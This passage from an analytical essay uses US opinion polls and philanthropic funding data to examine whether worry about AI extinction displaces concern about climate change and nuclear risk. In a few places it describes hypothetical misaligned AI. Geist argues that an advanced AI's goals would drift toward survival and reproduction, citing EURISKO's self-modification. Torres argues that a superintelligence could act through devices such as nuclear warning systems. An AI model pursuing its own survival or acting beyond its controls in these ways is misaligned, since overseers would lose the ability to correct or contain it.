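These shares add up to 418 per cent, so the average respondent was concerned about just over four of the nine. Since 17 per cent were concerned about none, the rest averaged five each. This is hard to reconcile with premise 1, that the public can sustain alarm about only one or two catastrophes. But being "somewhat concerned" is much weaker than alarm, and ticking a box takes almost no effort. A quarter of respondents expressed concern about aliens, which suggests that some people will say they are concerned about almost anything on a list.

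Before naming any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about human extinction in general. 43 per cent were concerned, fewer than for AI alone and far fewer than for nuclear weapons. This is illogical, because anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also fear that humanity will end. Naming a cause probably makes extinction easier to picture, as one would expect from Pinker's argument about imagination. A poll that asks only about AI may therefore make people seem more worried about extinction than they usually are.

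### Do the same people hold both worries?

At least 15 per cent of YouGov's respondents must have been concerned about both AI and climate change, although YouGov did not publish the exact share. Forty-six per cent were concerned about AI and 52 per cent about climate change, which adds up to 98, but only 83 per cent were concerned about something, so at least 15 per cent were counted twice. The same calculation for AI and nuclear weapons gives at least 29 per cent (46 + 66 − 83). So at least three in ten of the people concerned about AI were also concerned about climate change, and at least six in ten were also concerned about nuclear weapons.

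If the worries were unrelated, about 24 per cent of people would have been concerned about both AI and climate change, and about 30 per cent about both AI and nuclear weapons. The smallest possible overlap between AI and nuclear weapons is almost 30 per cent, so people who feared AI can't have been much less likely than others to fear nuclear weapons. The smallest possible overlap between AI and climate change is too low to rule out some competition between those two worries.

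Among adults under 30, 60 per cent were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 30 per cent of those aged 65 and over. The young were also more worried than the old about climate change, by a similar margin, but concern about nuclear weapons and world war was about equal across age groups.

In 2023 AI did not divide Americans by politics the way climate change did. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that year about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives. Concern about AI has therefore grown mainly among liberals, who were already the Americans most worried about climate change.

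This would be surprising if people who worry about the climate could not take on another worry. But a critic could argue that any fall in concern about the climate would appear mainly among liberals, since conservatives worry little about it to begin with. National worry about global warming held steady up to April 2026, but that could hide a modest fall among liberals. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, a ten-point fall among them would lower the national figure by only 2.5 points, which a survey of 1,000 people could easily miss. To rule this out, YouGov would need to compare liberals' ratings of climate change and nuclear weapons in 2023 and 2026, and ideally interview the same liberals both times.

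Worry about AI may have risen among liberals because they are more willing to believe scientists who warn of danger, in which case the same people would tend to worry about the climate too. Or liberals may be reacting to President Trump, who promotes AI and dismisses warnings about extinction. Both causes would then draw support from his opponents. That would still count against crowding out, but it could give concern about AI the same partisan reputation that has held back climate policy. There are already signs of this. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans.

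### What a limit of three does to the answers

YouGov has also repeatedly asked people to select up to three dangers they think are most likely to cause human extinction. It asked 1,128 adult citizens in August 2025, in a survey on AI (YouGov (2025)), and 1,101 in September 2025, in a survey on the Rapture, the belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven (YouGov (2025)). The table compares these answers with those from 2023.

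| When YouGov asked | Nuclear war | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 55% | 38% | 17% |
| August 2025 | 55% | 34% | 16% |
| September 2025 | 51% | 35% | 12% |

AI looks like a much smaller worry here than in the separate ratings. In 2023, 46 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI ending humanity, but only 17 per cent chose it as one of the three most likely causes. The figure for nuclear war fell far less, from 66 per cent to 55. Part of the difference arises because one question is about concern and the other about likelihood. But the limit of three also lowers the percentages most for dangers that people would rank fourth or fifth.

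The limit can also make concern about AI seem to crowd out other concerns, because people who have already chosen three dangers must drop one to add AI, even if they fear the dropped one as much as ever. If they rated each danger separately, they could raise AI's score without lowering the others.

Many respondents had a choice left over, so they could have added AI without dropping another danger. The August 2025 answers add up to 208 per cent, and 10 per cent of respondents said they didn't know, so the others chose about 2.3 dangers each on average. The limit still constrained anyone who used all three choices, and they may be the people who worry most.

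The series shows no crowding out, despite this built-in bias towards it. Climate change was three or four points lower in 2025 than in 2023, but AI's share fell too. Most of these changes are small enough to be sampling error, since each of the 2025 surveys had a margin of about four points. The September respondents had also just answered ten questions about God, the Bible and the end of the world, which may have changed what came to mind. Still, only 12 per cent chose AI in the month that Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

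The limit matters most when comparing the parties. In August 2025, 56 per cent of Democrats and 12 per cent of Republicans chose climate change, while 12 per cent of Democrats and 18 per cent of Republicans chose AI. The lower figure for AI among Democrats may reflect the limit on choices rather than climate worry reducing their worry about AI. More than half of Democrats used one choice on climate change, more than half used one on nuclear war, and 35 per cent used one on a pandemic. When people could rate AI by itself in September 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans. Opinion had probably also changed over the intervening year, so the reversal isn't a reliable measure of the limit's effect.

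The pattern by age is the opposite. Adults under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to choose climate change (49 per cent to 26) and AI (21 per cent to 11), and slightly more likely to choose nuclear war (61 per cent to 56). Respondents could choose only a limited number of options, and the younger adults chose pandemics, asteroids and volcanoes less often.

### The warnings and polls of September 2026

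Several pollsters asked about extinction in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and other warnings from inside AI companies were in the news. Two Anthropic employees who work on AI development gave AI a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity within ten years, according to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社). The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had called for slower development of advanced AI, as had Elon Musk.

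The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. These add up to 63 per cent. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70 per cent saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 per cent of Trump voters. Fear of AI is therefore much less partisan than fear of climate change, even after the rise among liberals.

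Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, found a higher figure of 73 per cent who were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. But 52 per cent said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, compared with 33 per cent who were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

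None of these published results includes matching questions about climate change or nuclear war, so they can't show whether the older fears fell. It is also hard to tell how much the warnings changed opinion. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its poll in March. The longest series, in Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), tracks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share more concerned rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was 52 per cent again in June 2026. Pew's question is about everyday AI, so people may have grown more afraid of extinction without this figure changing. But general unease about AI did not rise steadily while climate coverage fell.

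In the *Politico* poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 24 per cent had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people evidently think a warning is sincere without trusting the person who gives it. Neither pollster reported whether this distrust extends to climate scientists or nuclear experts.

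### Do Americans fear AI more than climate change?

Of these polls, Chapman University's annual Survey of American Fears, which asks people how afraid they are of many things, seems to help the critic most. In October, Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reported that Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change. Chapman surveyed 1,221 adults online in April, according to カラパイア's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026), a Japanese summary, so the results can't reflect the September warnings.

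The two AI fears in Chapman's top ten were harm to the political process, which frightened 51.9 per cent of respondents, and harm to the economy, which frightened 49.7 per cent. Neither is a fear of superintelligence. Fear of AI harming the environment ranked 18th. That fear concerns both AI and the environment, so it is hard to describe as one concern displacing the other.

AI entered the top ten fears for the first time in 2026 partly because the researchers asked more about it. That year's survey was the first with a separate set of questions on fears about AI, according to *Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!* (Ayhan, 2026), a Turkish translation of a science news report. The only AI fear measured in earlier surveys was of AI replacing people at work. It stood at 46.8 per cent in Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2024* (2024) and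 49.2 per cent a year later. This fear was not in the 2026 top ten, where the lowest figure was 47.3 per cent, so it must have fallen by about two points or more even as AI entered the list.

It was also not new for an AI fear to outrank climate change. Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)* (2025) reports that 38.4 per cent of respondents in 2024 and 41.5 per cent in 2025 feared climate change affecting the place where they live. Fear of AI replacing workers was well above that in both years. But both fears rose, climate change by about three points and AI replacing workers by more than two. In 2026 climate change ranked slightly above AI replacing people at work, though a different wording of the climate question could have contributed to that.

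Rankings can mislead even when people rate each fear separately. Biological warfare was outside the top ten in 2025 and entered it in 2026, although the share of people afraid of it fell from 52.3 per cent to 48.2. It moved up because other fears fell further. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer* (Tangermann, 2026) also relied on the ranking. In the survey, 51.9 per cent feared AI harming politics and 51.8 per cent feared a loved one becoming seriously ill, a difference far too small to mean anything in a survey of this size.

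Many fears fell between 2025 and 2026, including fear of AI replacing workers. Fear of corrupt officials fell by 8.0 points, fear of economic collapse by 7.6 and fear of a loved one's illness by 7.1, according to a comparison of the 2026 top ten with Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025). Pew found almost no change in general concern about AI over roughly the same period. A change in how people respond to the survey would explain such a broad decline better than a surge in fear of AI that crowded out other fears.

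Fear of nuclear war is harder to track because Chapman University's questions name particular countries. Fear of Russia using nuclear weapons was at 55.8 per cent in 2024 and 53.7 per cent in 2025. In 2026 no question about nuclear weapons reached the top ten, so if the researchers asked about Russia again, that fear fell by at least six points. Fear of the United States becoming involved in another world war rose from 55.3 per cent in 2025 to 58 per cent in 2026, moving from sixth place to second. Christopher Bader, the sociologist who founded the survey, thought the conflict with Iran was the likely reason. People seem to have adjusted their fears to the wars in the news, and fear of a world war, the closest item to nuclear war in the 2026 top ten, grew in the same year that AI entered the list.

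### Fear without priority

People can fear a danger without wanting politicians to deal with it first. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of those surveyed thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

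That leaves only about 2 per cent who both expected extinction and named AI, or roughly 7 per cent of those who expected it. Of the remaining 73 per cent, about 4 points named AI, or between 5 and 6 per cent of that group. These shares are approximate because the figures are rounded, but voters who believed that AI would probably kill everyone seem to have been hardly any more likely than others to treat it as a priority. Those who named AI may have been thinking mostly of jobs.

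The 6 per cent also limits how much AI could have displaced. Voters could choose only two issues each, so AI did compete with other issues, but in June 2026 it took just 6 of the 200 percentage points available. Even if every voter who chose AI would otherwise have chosen climate change, climate change would have lost only 6 points. The real loss must be smaller, since some of them would otherwise have named the economy or health care.

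Climate change is in a similar position, since it worries most Americans but comes near the bottom of Yale's ranking of voters' priorities. Voters rank both AI and climate change below problems they encounter more often, such as prices, and neither issue is displacing the other.

Besides people's reluctance to think about death, Trippenbach and colleagues give other reasons why warnings of extinction mobilise few of them. People tend to underestimate exponential growth, so they don't expect a technology that seems merely useful today to become dangerous within a few years. They also can't connect extinction with their own lives, as they can losing a job or seeing a child become dependent on a chatbot. When the researchers tested messages on the public, those about jobs and children did best and those about existential risk did worst. If they are right, campaigners who talk about extinction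 are unlikely to draw much public concern away from other issues.

Jain also argues that AI will remain a theoretical danger to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls gave little sign of how strongly voters would react until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. The comparison suggests that voters may not keep ranking AI so low. The September warnings came three months after The Argument's survey, and a disaster caused by AI could push the subject up voters' lists within weeks. Climate change might then lose some of the little priority it has, which would fit Downs's account of how a dramatic event brings an issue to public attention.

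### Where the two audiences meet

Local opposition to data centres is the clearest example of people who worry about AI and people who worry about the environment acting together. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states on 3 November 2026, most of which would restrict construction. Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

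Opponents of data centres mostly objected to higher electricity bills, heavy water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Someone can object for these reasons without believing in either superintelligence or climate change, which helps to explain why the opposition crosses party lines. A person who fears extinction from AI can vote the same way as a neighbour who wants to protect the town's wells, and neither has to give up a worry. But such a coalition may not last beyond the local dispute. A company that paid for its own solar power and recycled its cooling water could satisfy the neighbour without reassuring the person who fears superintelligence.

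## Nuclear-risk organisations: the Doomsday Clock and the donors

Voters can start worrying about AI without giving up another worry, but an organisation with limited staff and money has to choose what to work on. Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and other scientists founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945 to warn people about nuclear weapons. Two years later the magazine created the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. The Bulletin first took climate change into account in setting the Clock in 2007, when it called the danger nearly as dire as the one from nuclear weapons. By the late 2010s its yearly Clock statements also discussed AI. The *2025 Annual Report* gives the Bulletin's subject as all existential threats that humans cause.

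In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) covers nuclear weapons first, citing three regional conflicts that involved nuclear powers, a new arms race and the approaching end of New START. On climate change, it cites record carbon dioxide levels and the Trump administration's campaign against renewable energy. It then covers biological risks, including "mirror life", laboratory-made cells whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones and which might spread unchecked through every ecosystem.

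The statement gives AI one paragraph of its own, about unreliable language models, military uses and disinformation, and a few lines in the passage on biology, because AI might help someone design a new pathogen. Neither the statement nor its longer companion, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), mentions superintelligence. The Bulletin treats AI mostly as something that worsens older dangers. In one of its four recommendations, it asks the United States, Russia and China to discuss AI in their armed forces, above all in the systems that control nuclear weapons. It also expects AI-generated falsehoods to hamper action on nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. If it is right, AI may distract people from those dangers more than warnings about AI do.

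The Doomsday Clock combines several dangers in one setting, so its hands would not move if the nuclear danger eased and the danger from AI grew by the same amount. Nobody can tell from the latest four-second change how much each danger contributed. Pinker called the clock a propaganda stunt in *Enlightenment Now* because it doesn't track objective indicators. Anders Sandberg, who studies existential risk, has complained that mixing many threats can paralyse people, which resembles Pinker's worry about fatalism.

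The Bulletin can, however, add a danger to the clock without reducing the weight of the others. Nuclear weapons still came first in 2026, almost two decades after the Bulletin added climate change. Some campaigners have also combined the causes. Eric Chivian (2018), who attacked Pinker in a comment on the Bulletin's website, helped to found International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War and later ran a Harvard centre on health and the global environment.

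### Both sides of the argument about superintelligence

In the summer of 2015 the Bulletin published Edward Moore Geist's review of *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Transcend Media Service reposted the review as *Is Artificial Intelligence Really an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015). Geist, a nuclear security fellow at Stanford, called superintelligence a problem that "probably does not exist" and said it should not distract people from the existential risks they already face. He thought the money for Bostrom's kind of AI safety research would do more good if spent on reducing those risks. He was making the critics' argument about money three years before Pinker's book.

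Geist based his confidence on the history of AI. Its founders had expected a few powerful methods of reasoning to make machines cleverer than people. Researchers found instead that a program's power came mostly from its knowledge, so a machine could not become superintelligent just by refining how it reasoned. They also found that, in the worst case, the time a program needs to answer even a simple question grows exponentially. Geist added that neural networks had yet to reason as well as some older programs, but this argument is much weaker now that AI systems prove famous theorems.

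Another of Geist's arguments is a reason to worry more, because if he was right, advanced AI will be harder to make safe than Bostrom thought. EURISKO, a program that could rewrite its own concepts and rules, won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982. But its maker, Douglas Lenat, had to watch for changes that would damage the program's control structure, and he eventually restricted its ability to modify itself. Geist inferred that the goals of an advanced AI would drift, probably towards survival and reproduction. He meant this as an objection to Bostrom's plan of giving a machine safe goals and relying on it to keep them.

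Two years later the Bulletin published a defence of the warnings, *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017). Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, had argued that a computer without emotions would not want to harm anyone. Torres replied that builders destroy ant colonies because the ants are in the way, not because they hate ants. Torres also argued that a superintelligence would not need a robot body, since it could act through any device within its reach, such as nuclear warning systems.

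### AI in nuclear command

Nuclear warning systems are one area where the dangers of AI and nuclear war overlap. Satellites and radar scan for missile launches, computers interpret the signals, officers judge whether an attack is real, and a national leader may have only minutes to respond. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's report of incoming American missiles was false. An officer may be less willing to overrule a system that is nearly always right and can't explain its conclusions.

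The head of US Strategic Command has said that a human will always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI could conceivably become part of the systems that support that decision. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists considers heavy dependence on such systems a serious danger even with a human in charge.

AI could also weaken deterrence, even without superintelligence. Missile submarines are hard to find, so a country that has them can retaliate after a surprise attack, and its enemies have little to gain from striking first. Geist worried about American drones designed to hunt submarines. If AI made submarines easy to find, a government in a crisis might fear losing its weapons and launch them early.

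Nuclear war could also increase the risk from AI. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) reports a warning from the grantmaker Carl Robichaud that frightened governments might rely more heavily on AI after a nuclear war, and so increase the risk from systems with the wrong goals. People who fear superintelligence therefore have a reason to work against nuclear war, and an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions would serve both causes. But it would not prevent a war that people start deliberately, or harm that an AI does by other means.

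### MacArthur's withdrawal

Organisations that work on nuclear risk suffered their largest recent loss of funding when the MacArthur Foundation, one of the biggest American charitable foundations, decided to leave the field. It announced the decision in 2021, along with a last round of grants worth $30 million, which ran until 2023. According to Toma, private donors had been giving about $47 million a year to nuclear work, and about $15 million of that, or a third, came from MacArthur. The foundation reportedly put its own share at around 45 per cent.

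The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* explains the decision. In 2015 the foundation had made nuclear weapons one of its "Big Bets", programmes with a time limit and an ambitious goal. The goal of this one was to eliminate stockpiles of material that could be used in weapons. A 2020 evaluation found that grantees had kept channels open between governments and helped bring about small reductions in nuclear material. But it found no "line-of-sight" to a stable system of nuclear controls by 2025 or an agreement on weapons material by 2030.

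Nothing in this account concerns AI, and MacArthur made the decision more than a year before ChatGPT was released. In Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, Valerie Chang, who headed the programme, also attributes the decision to the foundation's midpoint review. The nuclear programme was one of four that MacArthur closed within a few years, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets*. MacArthur may have had reasons it didn't give, but there is no sign that alarm about superintelligence was one of them.

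Donors had been leaving the field for decades. Persbo and Seyle report in *Reclaiming Relevance* (2025) that 75 foundations made grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. The Cold War had ended, some donors thought arms control had stalled, and others doubted that private money had made much difference. Attention was also moving to terrorism and civil wars, which was a kind of crowding out by other conflicts. Persbo and Seyle, who both work for an organisation that funds peacebuilding, mention AI only as a change in how armies fight.

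The yearly totals, which Manifold's *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* takes from a database of peace and security grants, rose before they fell:

| Year | Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

Nuclear-risk funding fell by about two-thirds between 2018 and 2021, before most of the public had heard much about superintelligence. The field is so small that a few large grants can distort a single year's total, and the latest totals may be too low if donors were slow to report.

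### Donors who worry about existential risk

MacArthur's exit tested whether donors who worry about existential risk cared about nuclear war. At first they seemed likely to replace most of MacArthur's money. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, hired Robichaud from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, another large nuclear funder, and planned to give about $10 million a year. Toma therefore expected a shortfall of only about $5 million. But much of Longview's money was to come from the Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. Longview's nuclear programme had only about $500,000 to give in 2023.

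Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest funder of work on existential risk and could have filled the gap. Instead, it raised its standard for grants and concentrated on AI safety and biosecurity. This is the clearest case in the critic's favour, because the donor took nuclear war seriously but chose to spend its money elsewhere.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the programmer Jaan Tallinn, may have moved in the same direction. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about $29 million of the fund's $34 million went to AI that year, and only about $161,000 to catastrophic risks other than AI and biology. The author's impression is that nuclear war used to get a larger share, but there is no equally careful count for earlier years. The author also noticed that many of the fund's past grantees had switched to AI. When an organisation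 switches, its experienced staff go with it, and a count of nuclear grants would not show that loss.

Other donors with the same concerns have added to nuclear funding. In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York launched a consortium with Longview, the charity Founders Pledge, the peacebuilding group PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. The members pledged up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie, according to Carnegie's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025).

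The first 12 grants, worth $5.44 million, followed in January 2026. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) names Longview as a backer of ten and Founders Pledge as a backer of one. Carnegie contributed just under $3 million, according to the list in its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026). So the other donors contributed about $2.45 million, but it is unclear how much of that came from Longview.

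Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* shows how a fund that covers every kind of global catastrophe divides its money. The fund made ten grants in 2025, worth $1.68 million in total. Three were mainly about nuclear weapons and came to $690,000, or 41 per cent. Six were mainly about AI (two of them about AI and biology together) and came to $890,000, or 53 per cent. The remaining $100,000 went to an academy for training arms control negotiators, to add advanced AI to its curriculum. It is hard to say which cause, if either, that grant took money from. The fund raised $8.25 million that year, far more than it spent, so a shortage of cash did not limit its nuclear grants.

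Nuclear funders are also beginning to support work on AI. Longview Philanthropy's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund gives particular attention to AI's effects on deterrence and command, and Carnegie is paying $400,000 for a programme that brings nuclear and AI policy together. Combining the two subjects can attract donors who would otherwise give only to AI, but it could also tempt nuclear specialists to add AI to every proposal and neglect older work such as tracking plutonium stocks.

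### How much could AI safety have taken?

Funding for AI safety has grown rapidly. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and forecasts more than $1 billion for 2026. The estimates for the main donors in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, although the totals include some double counting and the 2026 figures are partly forecasts and targets.

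Climate philanthropy is much larger. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to limit climate change in 2024, about 2.1 per cent of all philanthropic giving.

Suppose that every dollar for AI safety would otherwise have gone to one of these causes. The cause would then have lost

share lost = AI safety money ÷ (money the cause receives now + AI safety money)

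The table gives the results, using $30 million for nuclear work, roughly the average for 2020 and 2021.

| Cause | Yearly giving | Share lost, at AI safety's 2025 level | Share lost, at its expected 2026 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | $11.7–18.4 billion | 3–5% | 9–14% |
| Nuclear risk | about $30 million | 95% | 98% |

For climate change, these figures are upper limits, and the true loss is probably close to zero. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2024* (2025) estimated climate giving for 2023 at $9.3 billion to $15.8 billion, so giving grew by about $2.5 billion in a year. That increase is more than AI safety is expected to receive in all of 2026. Helen Mountford, who heads ClimateWorks, says in the Packard Foundation's *In conversation Nancy Lindborg and Helen Mountford* that early signs suggest giving held firm or rose again in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund even opened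 a $2 million to $4 million round of climate grants in 2026.

The 95 per cent figure for nuclear risk needs more careful interpretation, because most of it is money the field never had. Nuclear work received $83.7 million in its best recent year. Even if all of the $56.5 million it lost between 2018 and 2021 had moved to AI safety, it would make up only a tenth of what AI safety received in 2025.

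But the nuclear field is so small that a minor change in donors' preferences would make a large difference to it. Five per cent of the money that went to AI safety in 2025, about $28 million, would have almost doubled the field's funding. Longview Philanthropy reports that the consortium's first round drew promising proposals worth more than $68 million and funded $5.4 million of them. Funding the rest would have cost about a ninth of what AI safety received in 2025.

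These totals show the size and timing of the changes, but not what donors would have done if they had never heard of superintelligence. Alexander guessed that existential-risk donors would turn to nuclear war or pandemics, which is plausible for a donor like Tallinn. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare, and might have spent the money on those instead. Some of the money exists only because of AI. Manifund expects $250 million in 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI.

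It is also unclear how much of the shift results from alarm. Coefficient Giving attributes its urgency to rapid progress in AI, the rise of programs that write software on their own, and the revenue of AI companies. Under Agar and Vilaça's distinction, this is a response to new evidence about the threat, so a critic has to show that the donor misjudged that evidence. Coefficient Giving also says that its main constraint is staff time. If so, funding AI safety need not reduce the money for nuclear grants, but experienced grantmakers who work on AI have less time to find nuclear projects to fund.
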